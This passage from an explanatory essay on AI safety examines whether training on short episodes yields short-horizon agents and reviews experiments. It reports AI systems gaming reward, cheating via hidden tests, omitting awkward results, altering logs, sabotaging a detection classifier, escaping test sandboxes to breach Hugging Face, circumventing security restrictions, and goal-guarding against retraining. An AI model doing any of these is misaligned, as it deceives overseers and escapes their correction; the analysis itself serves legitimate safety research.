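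Suppose an AI has a day to test a new method for catching misbehaviour in other AI systems. An honest report of the mixed results gets 7 out of 10 from a reviewer. A report that leaves out two awkward experiments gets 9 if the reviewer doesn't notice and 0 if the reviewer does. The AI scores higher on average by leaving them out if the chance of being caught is below about 22%. The reviewer settles the score that afternoon, so a failure of the method a year later has no effect on it, just as the harm D had no effect on the choice between 10 and 10.1.

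Mallen thinks this matters most for AI safety research and strategy, because both are hard to check. Research that makes AI more capable is easier to check, since developers can run the new system and see whether it performs better. So the same AI could speed up progress in capabilities while producing unreliable safety research. Developers might then build much stronger systems with false confidence in their safeguards, and perhaps leave safety decisions to AI altogether. A system that doesn't seek power could thus contribute to a loss of control by giving bad advice.

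Mallen raises several of this argument's weak points. Poor work on hard-to-check problems may have little to do with the AI's motives. Training gives it less feedback on such problems, so it may just be bad at them. The effect on safety also depends on how much people rely on AI for safety research. Potemkin work could ruin a plan that counts mainly on AI to solve the safety problem, but if people expect to slow down and do most of the research themselves, less useful AI might even give them more time.

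The most direct remedy is to score the AI's work more accurately. A fitness-seeker should adapt quickly to a new standard, because it mainly has to learn what now earns a high score. Mallen suggests that developers improve their scoring of safety research towards the end of training, or just tell the AI how they will judge its work, if it has learned to trust such descriptions. This could help a lot with careless mistakes, but someone still has to be able to tell good safety research from bad, which is hardest for the most important work.

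### How far the damage reaches

An AI can do lasting harm without people losing control of it. If an AI destroys a company's records or starts a run on a bank, people may suffer for years, but they can still switch the AI off, change its training and repair some of the damage. The natural reply to concern about these cases is that people will notice the harm and correct it.

This reply works better for a myopic agent than for a schemer. Once its deadline has passed, a myopic agent has no reason to hide the damage or resist the repairs. The total harm then depends largely on how quickly people act. If AI agents do 100,000 jobs a day and one in 10,000 causes lasting harm, stopping them after a day leaves ten cases to deal with, while stopping them after a month leaves about 300.

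People responded fairly quickly to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, two days after the first serious intrusion, and OpenAI shut down the research models involved later that month. But people had a chance to act much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had been using and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents found another route within days.

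Better monitoring can shorten such delays. OpenAI says that its current system, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging for visible harms, but monitoring helps less with Potemkin work, where the people who need to correct the problem think everything is going well.

Correction also comes too late if a single action does enough damage. Suppose an agent has to finish a laboratory's experiments on a dangerous virus by five o'clock, and saves an hour by skipping a containment step. It could start an epidemic without pursuing any goal beyond that afternoon. That would be a catastrophe even though people never lost control of the AI. Besides a strong optimizer with a short horizon, such cases require that somebody give it access to something very dangerous and that the careless option score better than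 the careful one. Developers and governments can do a lot about both conditions.

Small harms can also add up to a loss of control if they damage people's means of correcting AI systems. In the OpenAI test, agents altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The changes they found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But people rely on such records to find out what an AI has done, and an agent that switches off a monitor to finish a job has no reason to switch it on again. People would lose control this way only if they overlooked many such changes, which is more likely if they leave the checking to AI systems whose own reports look thorough but aren't.

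## Does training on short episodes produce short-horizon agents?

All of this assumes that developers can make a short-horizon agent. The obvious method is to train an AI on short episodes, so that its score depends only on what happens within, say, an hour. But training acts on behaviour, and AIs with very different goals can behave in the same way while people are scoring them. For example, an AI that wants to please its users for the next hour and one that wants to run the company in ten years may both write excellent code during a training episode.

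### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The *intuitive episode* is whatever stretch of activity developers choose to score and call an episode, such as a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the training.

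Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode, and it discourages the model from giving up reward within the episode for the sake of something later. This is Carlsmith's most basic reason to doubt that training will produce beyond-episode goals, and it applies whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year.

One limit of this argument is that a long-term goal may not reduce the reward a model gets in training. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that aims to get as many coins as possible, ever, could earn the same reward as one that aims only to get as many as possible in ten minutes, and training might produce the long-term goal because it is simpler. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which can't have selected people for their effects a trillion years from now because it has run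 for only a few billion years, yet some people care about that future.

The other limit is that the argument is true by definition, so it doesn't tell developers how long the incentivized episode is for any particular training method. They can easily get this wrong. For example, language models reuse their internal calculations from earlier words when they predict later ones, so training also rewards calculations that only help later. Someone who treated each predicted word as a separate episode would underestimate the episode's length.

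*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) measured this in Pythia-410M, a small language model. It split each training adjustment into the part that improved the prediction of the next word and the part that improved later predictions. The next-word part was consistently larger, so training mostly, but not entirely, improved the immediate prediction. The paper also trained GPT-2, another small model, to multiply. Putting extra zeros in front of the numbers made the normally trained model more accurate, presumably because it could use the extra positions to prepare its answer, but made a version trained only on immediate predictions less accurate. This shows that the incentivized episode can be longer than the unit that developers score, although preparing for a later word in the same text is very different from wanting something to happen next year.

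### Cooperating with a future self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners that should be completely short-sighted really are. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice, so its reward at each step depends on whether it cooperates or defects now and on what it did the step before.

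| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next step. An agent that maximizes discounted reward should therefore cooperate if its discount factor γ is above 0.5, and defect if γ is 0. Simple learners with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect.

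Krueger and colleagues then added an *outer loop*, a second layer of training. It ran many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each learner still had a γ of 0, many began to cooperate when the population was large. A learner that has just cooperated gets a higher reward than one that has just defected, so the outer loop tended to copy the cooperators.

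This happened even when the outer loop made its selection after every step, using only that step's rewards. Krueger and colleagues think the loop was exploiting a correlation, since a learner that is likely to cooperate now probably also cooperated a step ago. They tested this with Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, without any outer loop. If the learner's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, its estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But if the learner usually repeats its previous action, the estimates shift in favor of cooperating, and if it always did so, they would be −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though γ was 0.

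So developers can set an agent's discount factor to zero and still get behaviour that gives up present reward for later reward. This doesn't mean the agent has a long-term goal. The learners in the outer-loop experiment had only one adjustable number and couldn't represent the future, and the reward for cooperating came just one step later.

A more realistic experiment simulated a news recommender that was supposed to predict what users would click. Adding the outer loop made its predictions improve faster, but also changed users' interests faster and more. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Among weaker learners, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training. In this experiment, only fairly strong learners exploited the incentive that the outer loop had exposed.

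Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this mostly returned cooperation to its original low level, although with ten learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work well for the recommender.

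Companies don't usually train their leading models with this kind of outer loop, but they do use a weaker form of it when they try several versions of a model and keep the ones they like best. Carlsmith expects this selection to influence models much less than the main training process does. That seems right when developers compare a few dozen versions, because the main process makes an enormous number of adjustments.

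Routine retraining may be a more important way for a short-sighted system to become far-sighted. Suppose a video site always shows the video that it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the next month. The system looks short-sighted because it picks one video at a time, but its predictions depend on what the site will show for the rest of the month. At first, they reflect the old system's choices. After the site retrains on new data, they reflect the improved system's choices, which lets it improve again. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that, in a simple setting, repeating this eventually gives the same result as planning over the whole period. It suggests treating the longest period the site measures as the system's real horizon. Real sites have poor estimates and changing users, and nobody has yet studied how much these weaken the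 effect.

A capable model might also reason its way to planning beyond the current episode. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as if it were deciding for every copy that reasons the same way. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests that such a model could do worse on the current example to make future examples easier for its copies. This is speculative, and ordinary training would penalize the model each time it did so.

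### Longer episodes

Developers increasingly want AI to do work that takes weeks, which gives them a reason to train on longer episodes. Carlsmith considers a month-long episode. As with the six-month research project, an on-episode reward-seeker would have more time to gain from seizing control, but training still wouldn't push it to care about the following year.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that the AI would get used to thinking about the distant results of its actions and become better at predicting them. If it did acquire a long-term goal, it would already have many of the habits needed to pursue it. He also has a vague intuition that an AI trained to care about a whole year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He admits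 he can't justify this, since "five minutes" isn't obviously a simpler idea than "a month".

Current models still handle delayed consequences poorly. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested 16 leading models on buying fruit and vegetables for simulated wholesalers over 90 days. In many of the runs, customers who received too little began ordering less several weeks later. The researchers examined 323 such runs by nine of the models. In 69 of them, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders, but in only 12 of those did it also protect all its customers from further shortages within three days. These figures measure competence over a simulated quarter and don't show how far into the future the models' goals extend.

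Bansal and colleagues at Oro AI also trained a smaller model by having it continue earlier runs from the middle. In a business it had never seen, the trained model went back on its decisions to protect customers about once per quarter, down from about six times before. It is uncertain whether its profits also rose. Customers will pay for this kind of persistence, but it is also one of the habits that Carlsmith thinks would make a long-term goal easier to pursue.

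Very long tasks are hard to train on directly. A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year after each attempt to score it. It could instead have people judge each day's work by how much they expect it to add to next year's profit. If this succeeds, the company has deliberately used one-day episodes to give the AI a goal that extends beyond the episode. If it fails, the AI may learn to impress the judges instead.

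Carlsmith sees a risk in using short episodes to train a long-term goal, even if the model does learn one. Judges who can only predict next year's results might not notice that a plan will make the company rich by harming others, whereas people who waited to see the results would. The training can't distinguish well between the long-term goal that developers intend and similar-looking ones, so it could accidentally produce a dangerous one.

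### Punishing what people discover later

Critics of Barak and Edelman's essay also think developers might create long-term goals while trying to fix short-term cheating. This is one of the two ways they think short-term training could go wrong. The critic who set out both used the example of an AI that writes software for a business.

The business could have people judge the AI's code by reading it, or it could run the code and reward the AI if all goes well for the first hour. Running the code is usually much more informative, especially once the AI is better at coding than the people who check its work. But this also rewards the AI for code that hides faults, alters logs or deletes users' complaints during that hour.

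Weeks later, the business may discover the cheating by talking to users or noticing that few have come back. It can then mark the episode as a failure and train the AI on it. The AI might learn not to tamper with its results, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that people would discover later. In Carlsmith's terms, the correction has lengthened the incentivized episode. If developers revise a score three months after the work, the score depends on three months of consequences, even if the task took an hour.

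Suppose developers start with 100 versions of a model. Ninety have short-term goals and cheat carelessly, five are honest, and five have long-term goals and cheat only when nobody will ever find out. A round of checks removes 90% of the careless cheaters, leaving nine of them and all ten of the others. The share with long-term goals rises from 5% to 26%, and a second round raises it to about 46%. The share of honest versions rises by the same amount, so the checks make the average version behave better, but the remaining versions are still as likely to have long-term goals as to be honest.

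The critic worries that if developers keep training away every failure they can discover and correct, the failures that remain will be those they can't correct, perhaps because AI systems have permanently taken control. In 2022 the critic estimated a 40% chance that current training methods would lead to serious tampering problems, but called this a wild guess. One attempt to avoid the problem is MONA, a training method that has an overseer approve steps in advance instead of rewarding their later results.

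Edelman, who posts on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, replied that businesses would have to ignore the danger for this to happen. He contrasted it with climate change, which is hard to stop because almost all of the damage from burning fuel falls on other people. He thought a deceptive AI was more like a dishonest employee or bad accounting, which put the company itself at risk and which companies take expensive precautions against. He also doubted that AIs would hide their actions well enough to keep people from becoming alarmed.

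The critic agreed that tampering would probably hurt companies somewhat, and that AIs wouldn't be very good at it until training made them so. But a company can often get rid of a harmful problem by training against the examples it has found, without fixing the cause. Companies will probably use an easy way to make AIs honest if one exists. Otherwise, the companies most willing to train away the symptoms will have an advantage, and others may decide they must do the same. Another critic compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each use solves an immediate problem but helps breed resistant bacteria.

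Edelman is probably right that companies will notice many failures. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some of the damage fell on OpenAI, which had to rebuild part of its own infrastructure. But noticing a failure only helps if the company then finds its cause. According to Redwood Research, a developer that finds its AI misaligned during a race has three bad options: deploy it anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind.

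### Long-term goals that score well

The critic's other mechanism could work even if nobody finds cheating. Suppose that partway through training, an AI happens to want as many telescopes as possible by the year 2100. If it understands that training changes models that score badly, it has a reason to score well so that it can keep this goal and act on it after training. The same would be true if it wanted violins instead. Many long-term goals therefore lead to good scores, but few short-term goals do, apart from wanting a good score. Training could reinforce either kind of goal, and the AI wouldn't have to be especially good at long-term planning.

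*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that AIs with a range of motives, including a desire for reward and an almost arbitrary long-term goal, could all behave in ways that reinforcement learning strongly favours. This makes it hard to identify a model's motives from its behaviour in training.

We can infer little from the number of long-term goals that lead to good scores, because training may be much less likely to produce some goals than others. Thorstad's objection to the power theorems is similar. An AI that wants telescopes must also work out that scoring well now will help it get them. Redwood Research notes that if the AI never uses its reasoning about when to stop trying to score well during training, that reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants to score well.

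Edelman gives another reason to expect short-term goals. An AI that wants a high score can get better at earning one over many thousands of episodes, because training strengthens whatever worked. An AI that wants something else, such as telescopes, has to work out in each episode that it should score well and how to do so, and he expects it to score lower. He also argues that to refute the essay, this mechanism would have to produce long-term goals extremely consistently. Otherwise, people could use the AIs with short-term goals against the rest.

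The critic agreed that inconsistent results would be much better but thought they could still be dangerous. Developers might be unable to tell which AIs had which goals. They might also reject AIs with short-term goals because those AIs kept tampering with their results, and so end up choosing AIs with long-term goals. The critic put the chance that this mechanism becomes a serious problem soon, and that simple fixes fail, at about 25%, but called it speculative.

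### Reward for whom?

An AI that wants reward may want it only for the current episode or for every copy of the same model. In 2026 Mallen and a co-author compared how likely training is to produce each kind. They call the second kind a *beyond-episode reward-seeker*. It is much more like a schemer than the first kind is, because it has a reason to cooperate with the other copies and to stay in use.

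The two motives lead to different behaviour when one episode affects another. For example, developers can ask a model to report honestly whether it cheated on an earlier task, and score the report separately. If honest reports score well, an on-episode reward-seeker does best by confessing. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might keep quiet so that developers don't remove the loophole, but its report would then score lower, so training pushes the model away from that choice. Similarly, if several copies work on one program and each is scored on its own part, training discourages a copy from neglecting its part to help the others.

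Much of today's training on tasks with checkable answers has no such interactions, so a beyond-episode reward-seeker may lose very little by caring about its copies. It may also have cared about them from the start. Before reinforcement learning, models learn from text that usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers often train them to have a consistent character. A model that learns to want reward may therefore want it for everything that shares its name.

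A beyond-episode reward-seeker could also protect its motive by *goal-guarding*, which means behaving during training as if it cared only about the current episode, so that training has nothing to correct. Such an AI would be more likely to pass developers' checks, because it wants to be deployed and would try to hide its cheating. But an AI that wants reward for its copies has constant opportunities to help them during training, and it may give itself away by taking one. An AI that wants telescopes doesn't face this temptation, because it can't get them during training anyway. A small change in the AI's idea of "itself" would also turn a beyond-episode reward-seeker into one that cares only about the current episode, or the reverse.

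Mallen and his co-author tentatively estimate that a reward-seeking model in the near future has a 55% chance of being an on-episode reward-seeker, a 25% chance of being a beyond-episode reward-seeker that guards its goals, and a 20% chance of being a beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't. They favour the on-episode kind mainly because they doubt that near-future models will be good at goal-guarding and expect the models' sense of self to be easy to change. The estimates are based on judgement rather than data, and they apply only to AIs that are reward-seekers. They still leave a 45% chance that such an AI cares about reward beyond the episode, which is high for anyone relying on short episodes to keep it short-sighted.

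A little experimental evidence suggests that training on short episodes does not always produce short-horizon agents. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model which had learned reward hacking also misbehaved in other ways. When researchers asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking and other worrying behaviour, the model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without being noticed. Nobody was going to use the classifier to score that episode, so an AI that wanted only a high score for the current task would have gained nothing by sabotaging it.

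This suggests that learning to cheat on short tasks can produce behaviour that serves something beyond those tasks. It doesn't show that the model had a stable long-term goal. The model may have learned to act like the kind of AI that cheats, and such an AI might sabotage a detector without planning to benefit from it. The result also doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect, because the researchers set out to make a model that hacked its rewards, although they used tasks from the training of real products.

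### Motives that change after training

Mallen argues that even if training produces an on-episode reward-seeker, the model might not remain one after deployment. Its work, its notes and its contact with other copies could change its motives without further training.

One cause could be that the AI's goal stops making sense. "Get a high reward" is a clear aim in training, but in deployment the AI may find good evidence that nobody is scoring it. It could then behave as if someone might be, fall back on other motives, or begin to think about what it really wants, with unpredictable results. Very ambitious tasks could also change its motives, since they allow large effects on the world and may be impossible to complete honestly. An AI that hides one failure might then have to hide the cover-up, and each step would give it more to lose if people found out.

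Even a very rare change like this could matter, because so many copies run at once. Suppose 100,000 copies are running, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of adopting an ambitious long-term goal. The chance that at least one does so within 30 days is about 95%. That copy has a reason to recruit others through shared files, messages or memory. A copy that cares only about its current reward has much less reason to spread its motives or defend them against change. Long-term goals could therefore prevail even if nearly every copy started with a short-term one.

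Traits have already spread in this way. Mallen gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also got each other involved through messages. But neither case shows a long-term goal spreading between copies. A single copy with a strange goal might easily fail to persuade the rest, particularly if developers had trained them to report it. Mallen suggests testing this by letting human testers control a small share of an AI's actions and seeing whether they can cause a safety failure elsewhere in the system.

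## Do observed failures grow with task length or with capability?

Experiments on current AI systems should help show whether failures come from long tasks or from strong models, but task length and model strength nearly always rise together because companies give their best models the longest jobs. Suppose a company's old model breaks a rule in 2% of its one-hour jobs, and its stronger new model breaks one in 12% of its ten-hour jobs. Three explanations fit these figures equally well, and their predictions differ only for combinations of model and job length that the company hasn't tried.

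| What causes the failures | Old model, 1 hour | Old model, 10 hours | New model, 1 hour | New model, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Capability | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Only the two together | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The company can easily try the new model on short jobs. It learns less from trying the old model on ten-hour jobs, because that model may get stuck in the first hour and never reach a point where breaking a rule would help. Task length is also a poor measure of planning horizon, because an agent can work for ten hours while planning only a few steps ahead.

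### Time horizons at the top of the range

METR's task time horizon can't separate task length from capability, because it measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. A model needs these abilities to get through a long task, so part of what people mean by a more capable model is that it can complete longer tasks.

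The figures are also very uncertain for the best models. METR estimates a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, leaving few that could show its limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

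*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR had them design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. A model's apparent strength therefore depends a good deal on whether a computer can check its answers.

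### When the model cheats

Cheating can change the estimate more than any of this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found ways to see hidden tests and hidden source code that revealed the answer.

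| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row is so wide because every run METR had on several of the long tasks was a cheating run, and excluding those runs left no data for these tasks. The cheating could be an effect of length, but long tasks are also harder to solve honestly, and a weaker model might not have found the loopholes. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

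The number of cheating runs counted also depends on how many are detected. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because monitoring that catches this would probably catch something worse. METR would be more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Observed failures could therefore fall as capability increases, even if the actual number of failures stayed the same or rose.

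### The same model on longer tasks

Other researchers have held the model fixed and varied the length of the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gave nine models a task that took two, four, eight or sixteen steps. Eight were perfect or nearly perfect at two steps, and all nine did far worse at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, made no mistakes at two or four steps but succeeded about one time in eight at sixteen.

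A constant risk of error per step doesn't explain that fall. To complete only one in eight sixteen-step tasks, the model would have to fail at about 12% of steps, and it would then fail about 40% of the four-step tasks too. The model must have made more errors per step in the longer tasks.

Failures may grow with task length partly because the agent has to work from a longer record. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same task was part of a longer history. The agents still had the information they needed, but they mostly lost track of the objective or got stuck repeating themselves.

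Studies like these have to measure length in a way that doesn't depend on how well the agent did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may be a result of errors rather than their cause. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring length as the number of actions in a reference solution. It tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families, and in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and task family, longer tasks had lower success rates. The longer tasks may still have been harder in other ways.

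Longer tasks don't have to fail more often if something corrects the errors. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right would almost never complete a million in a row. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it among many agents and discarding replies that showed signs of trouble.

But these are all failures of competence. An agent that loses track of a task after sixteen steps frustrates its users, but it would also lose track of a sixteen-step plan to take over a data centre.

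### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error comes from variance. The paper calls variance's share of the error *error-incoherence*. It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues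 used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

Real models make both kinds of error. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at about a third of METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was inconsistent. Harder questions take more reasoning, so to separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts by the same model at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially less consistent.

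This nearly isolates length, but the models themselves determined how long each attempt was, and a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So more reasoning doesn't in itself seem to make a model erratic, though a model that reasons for unusually long on a question is more likely to be erratic.

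They also varied capability by testing Qwen3 models of different sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. "Less consistent" here means that variance made up a larger share of the total error, which can happen even when variance itself falls. For example, if a larger model reduces bias² from 60 to 20 and variance from 40 to 30, its total error halves while variance's share rises from 40% to 60%.

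In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

The researchers expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. If that is right, it counts against scenarios in which an AI follows a secret plan for months. Their results are much weaker evidence about a strong optimizer with the wrong objective, because the tests had clear right answers and the researchers didn't think the models' training objectives were meaningfully misspecified. They worry that where developers specify the objective badly, the resulting bias would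 make up most of the error as models improve. A model that has learned to cheat on a test makes this kind of error, and may do so very consistently.

### Drifting away from a goal

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent keeps to its goal during a long run. Four models each managed a simulated investment fund, with the goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The instructions told the agent to maximize profit first, as a step towards that goal, and then return to cutting emissions. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 rounds of trading or more than 90,000 tokens (words or word fragments). They then checked whether the agent bought low-emission shares and sold the others over the next ten rounds.

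All four models drifted further from the emissions goal after a longer profit phase, so length had an effect within each model. Drift also differed greatly between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two more capable models, showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, and only a slight tendency to keep its old shares.

Greater capability didn't always reduce drift. In another test, the agent's goal was profit, and staff and investors sent messages urging it to focus on emissions instead. When the goal was plainly worded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 on a drift scale from 0 to 1, while the two weaker models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Firmer instructions greatly reduced drift in all four models.

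The researchers also investigated why longer profit phases had this effect. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, the agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If so, an agent that spends a long time gathering money or influence as a means to some end might keep gathering it afterwards. However, these were 2024 models following goals in a prompt, and the researchers advise against using the test to compare newer models.

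In long conversations, models may stop following prohibitions sooner than other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that were instructed not to use bullet points and to include an incident number in each reply. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included the incident number. The twelve models in the study showed four patterns of behaviour, so this decline isn't universal. Still, most safety rules are prohibitions, and an agent that stops following one during a long job may do harm without having any long-term goal.

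### Models that don't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved when the company's staff used it. When security restrictions blocked earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying and looked for a way around the restrictions. In one case, it spent an hour finding one, then followed the task's guidelines and published results that it was supposed to share only inside the company. In another, it disguised what it was doing to get past an automatic check, and told the user so.

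OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews a whole run rather than single actions. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept the new model's behaviour acceptable for longer. This is some evidence that length matters in itself. But OpenAI gives no failure rates, and the model, the length of its runs and its tendency to keep trying all changed at once.

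According to OpenAI, persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule, a run of ten actions has about a 1% chance of including a violation, and a run of 100 actions has about a 10% chance. The agent is no more likely to break a rule at the hundredth action than at the first, but counting only bad runs would make it seem ten times as dangerous on long tasks.

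Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested persistence separately in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*. They gave four models long tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a written rule. Making the models more persistent raised the share of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with everything or said they trusted the agent. It fell back to roughly the level without added persistence when the user asked for the reason behind each action before allowing the next.

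Persistence is thus a third possible cause, and developers add it on purpose so that their best models can do long tasks. It has little to do with looking far ahead, since an agent may retry a blocked step 500 times without planning beyond that step. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also working on tasks that were probably impossible, so persistence may explain part of their behaviour.

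### Asking models about the future

None of these experiments measures how far into the future a model's goals reach. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. If $2,000 is the least a model would accept in a year instead of $1,000 now, it values a dollar a year from now at 50 cents today.

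GPT-4o's answers didn't fit the usual discounting with a constant γ. They fitted a *hyperbolic* curve much better, where a reward n months away has a weight of

1/(1 + kn).

k sets how steeply the model discounts future rewards. At k = 0.1, a reward keeps 45% of its value after one year and 14% after five. Discounting with a constant γ that also left 45% after one year would leave only 2% after five. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

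The shape of the curve alone doesn't support this conclusion. A hyperbolic model with k = 2 would give a reward five years away less than 1% of its value, whereas a model with a constant monthly γ of 0.99 would give it 55%. The method also has several weaknesses:

- The money was imaginary, and a language model has no obvious use for $1,000.
- People tend to discount hyperbolically, so a model that has learned from their writing may just be giving a typical human answer.
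- A very patient investor would also take $1,000 now if it could earn enough interest, so the answers may partly reflect beliefs about interest rates.
- The main analysis excludes models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

It is also uncertain how far such preferences guide behaviour. When models answered open-ended questions in the same paper, even the largest named their top-ranked option only somewhat more than 60% of the time. The preferences also change in mixed ways as capability rises. Larger models more strongly disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but they were also more opposed to people changing the models' values. And a model could give very patient answers about money while seeking only a high score in the current episode of its actual work.

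### What a better experiment would measure

A better experiment would fill in all the columns of the table at the start of this section. It would test several models on short and long versions of the same tasks, with steps of equal difficulty and the same tools, prompts and supervision. The researchers would define length by the shortest known solution. They would also have to set persistence separately, as Lee and colleagues did. Some tasks would have to be ones the weaker models could finish, because otherwise the comparison would mostly show which models got stuck.

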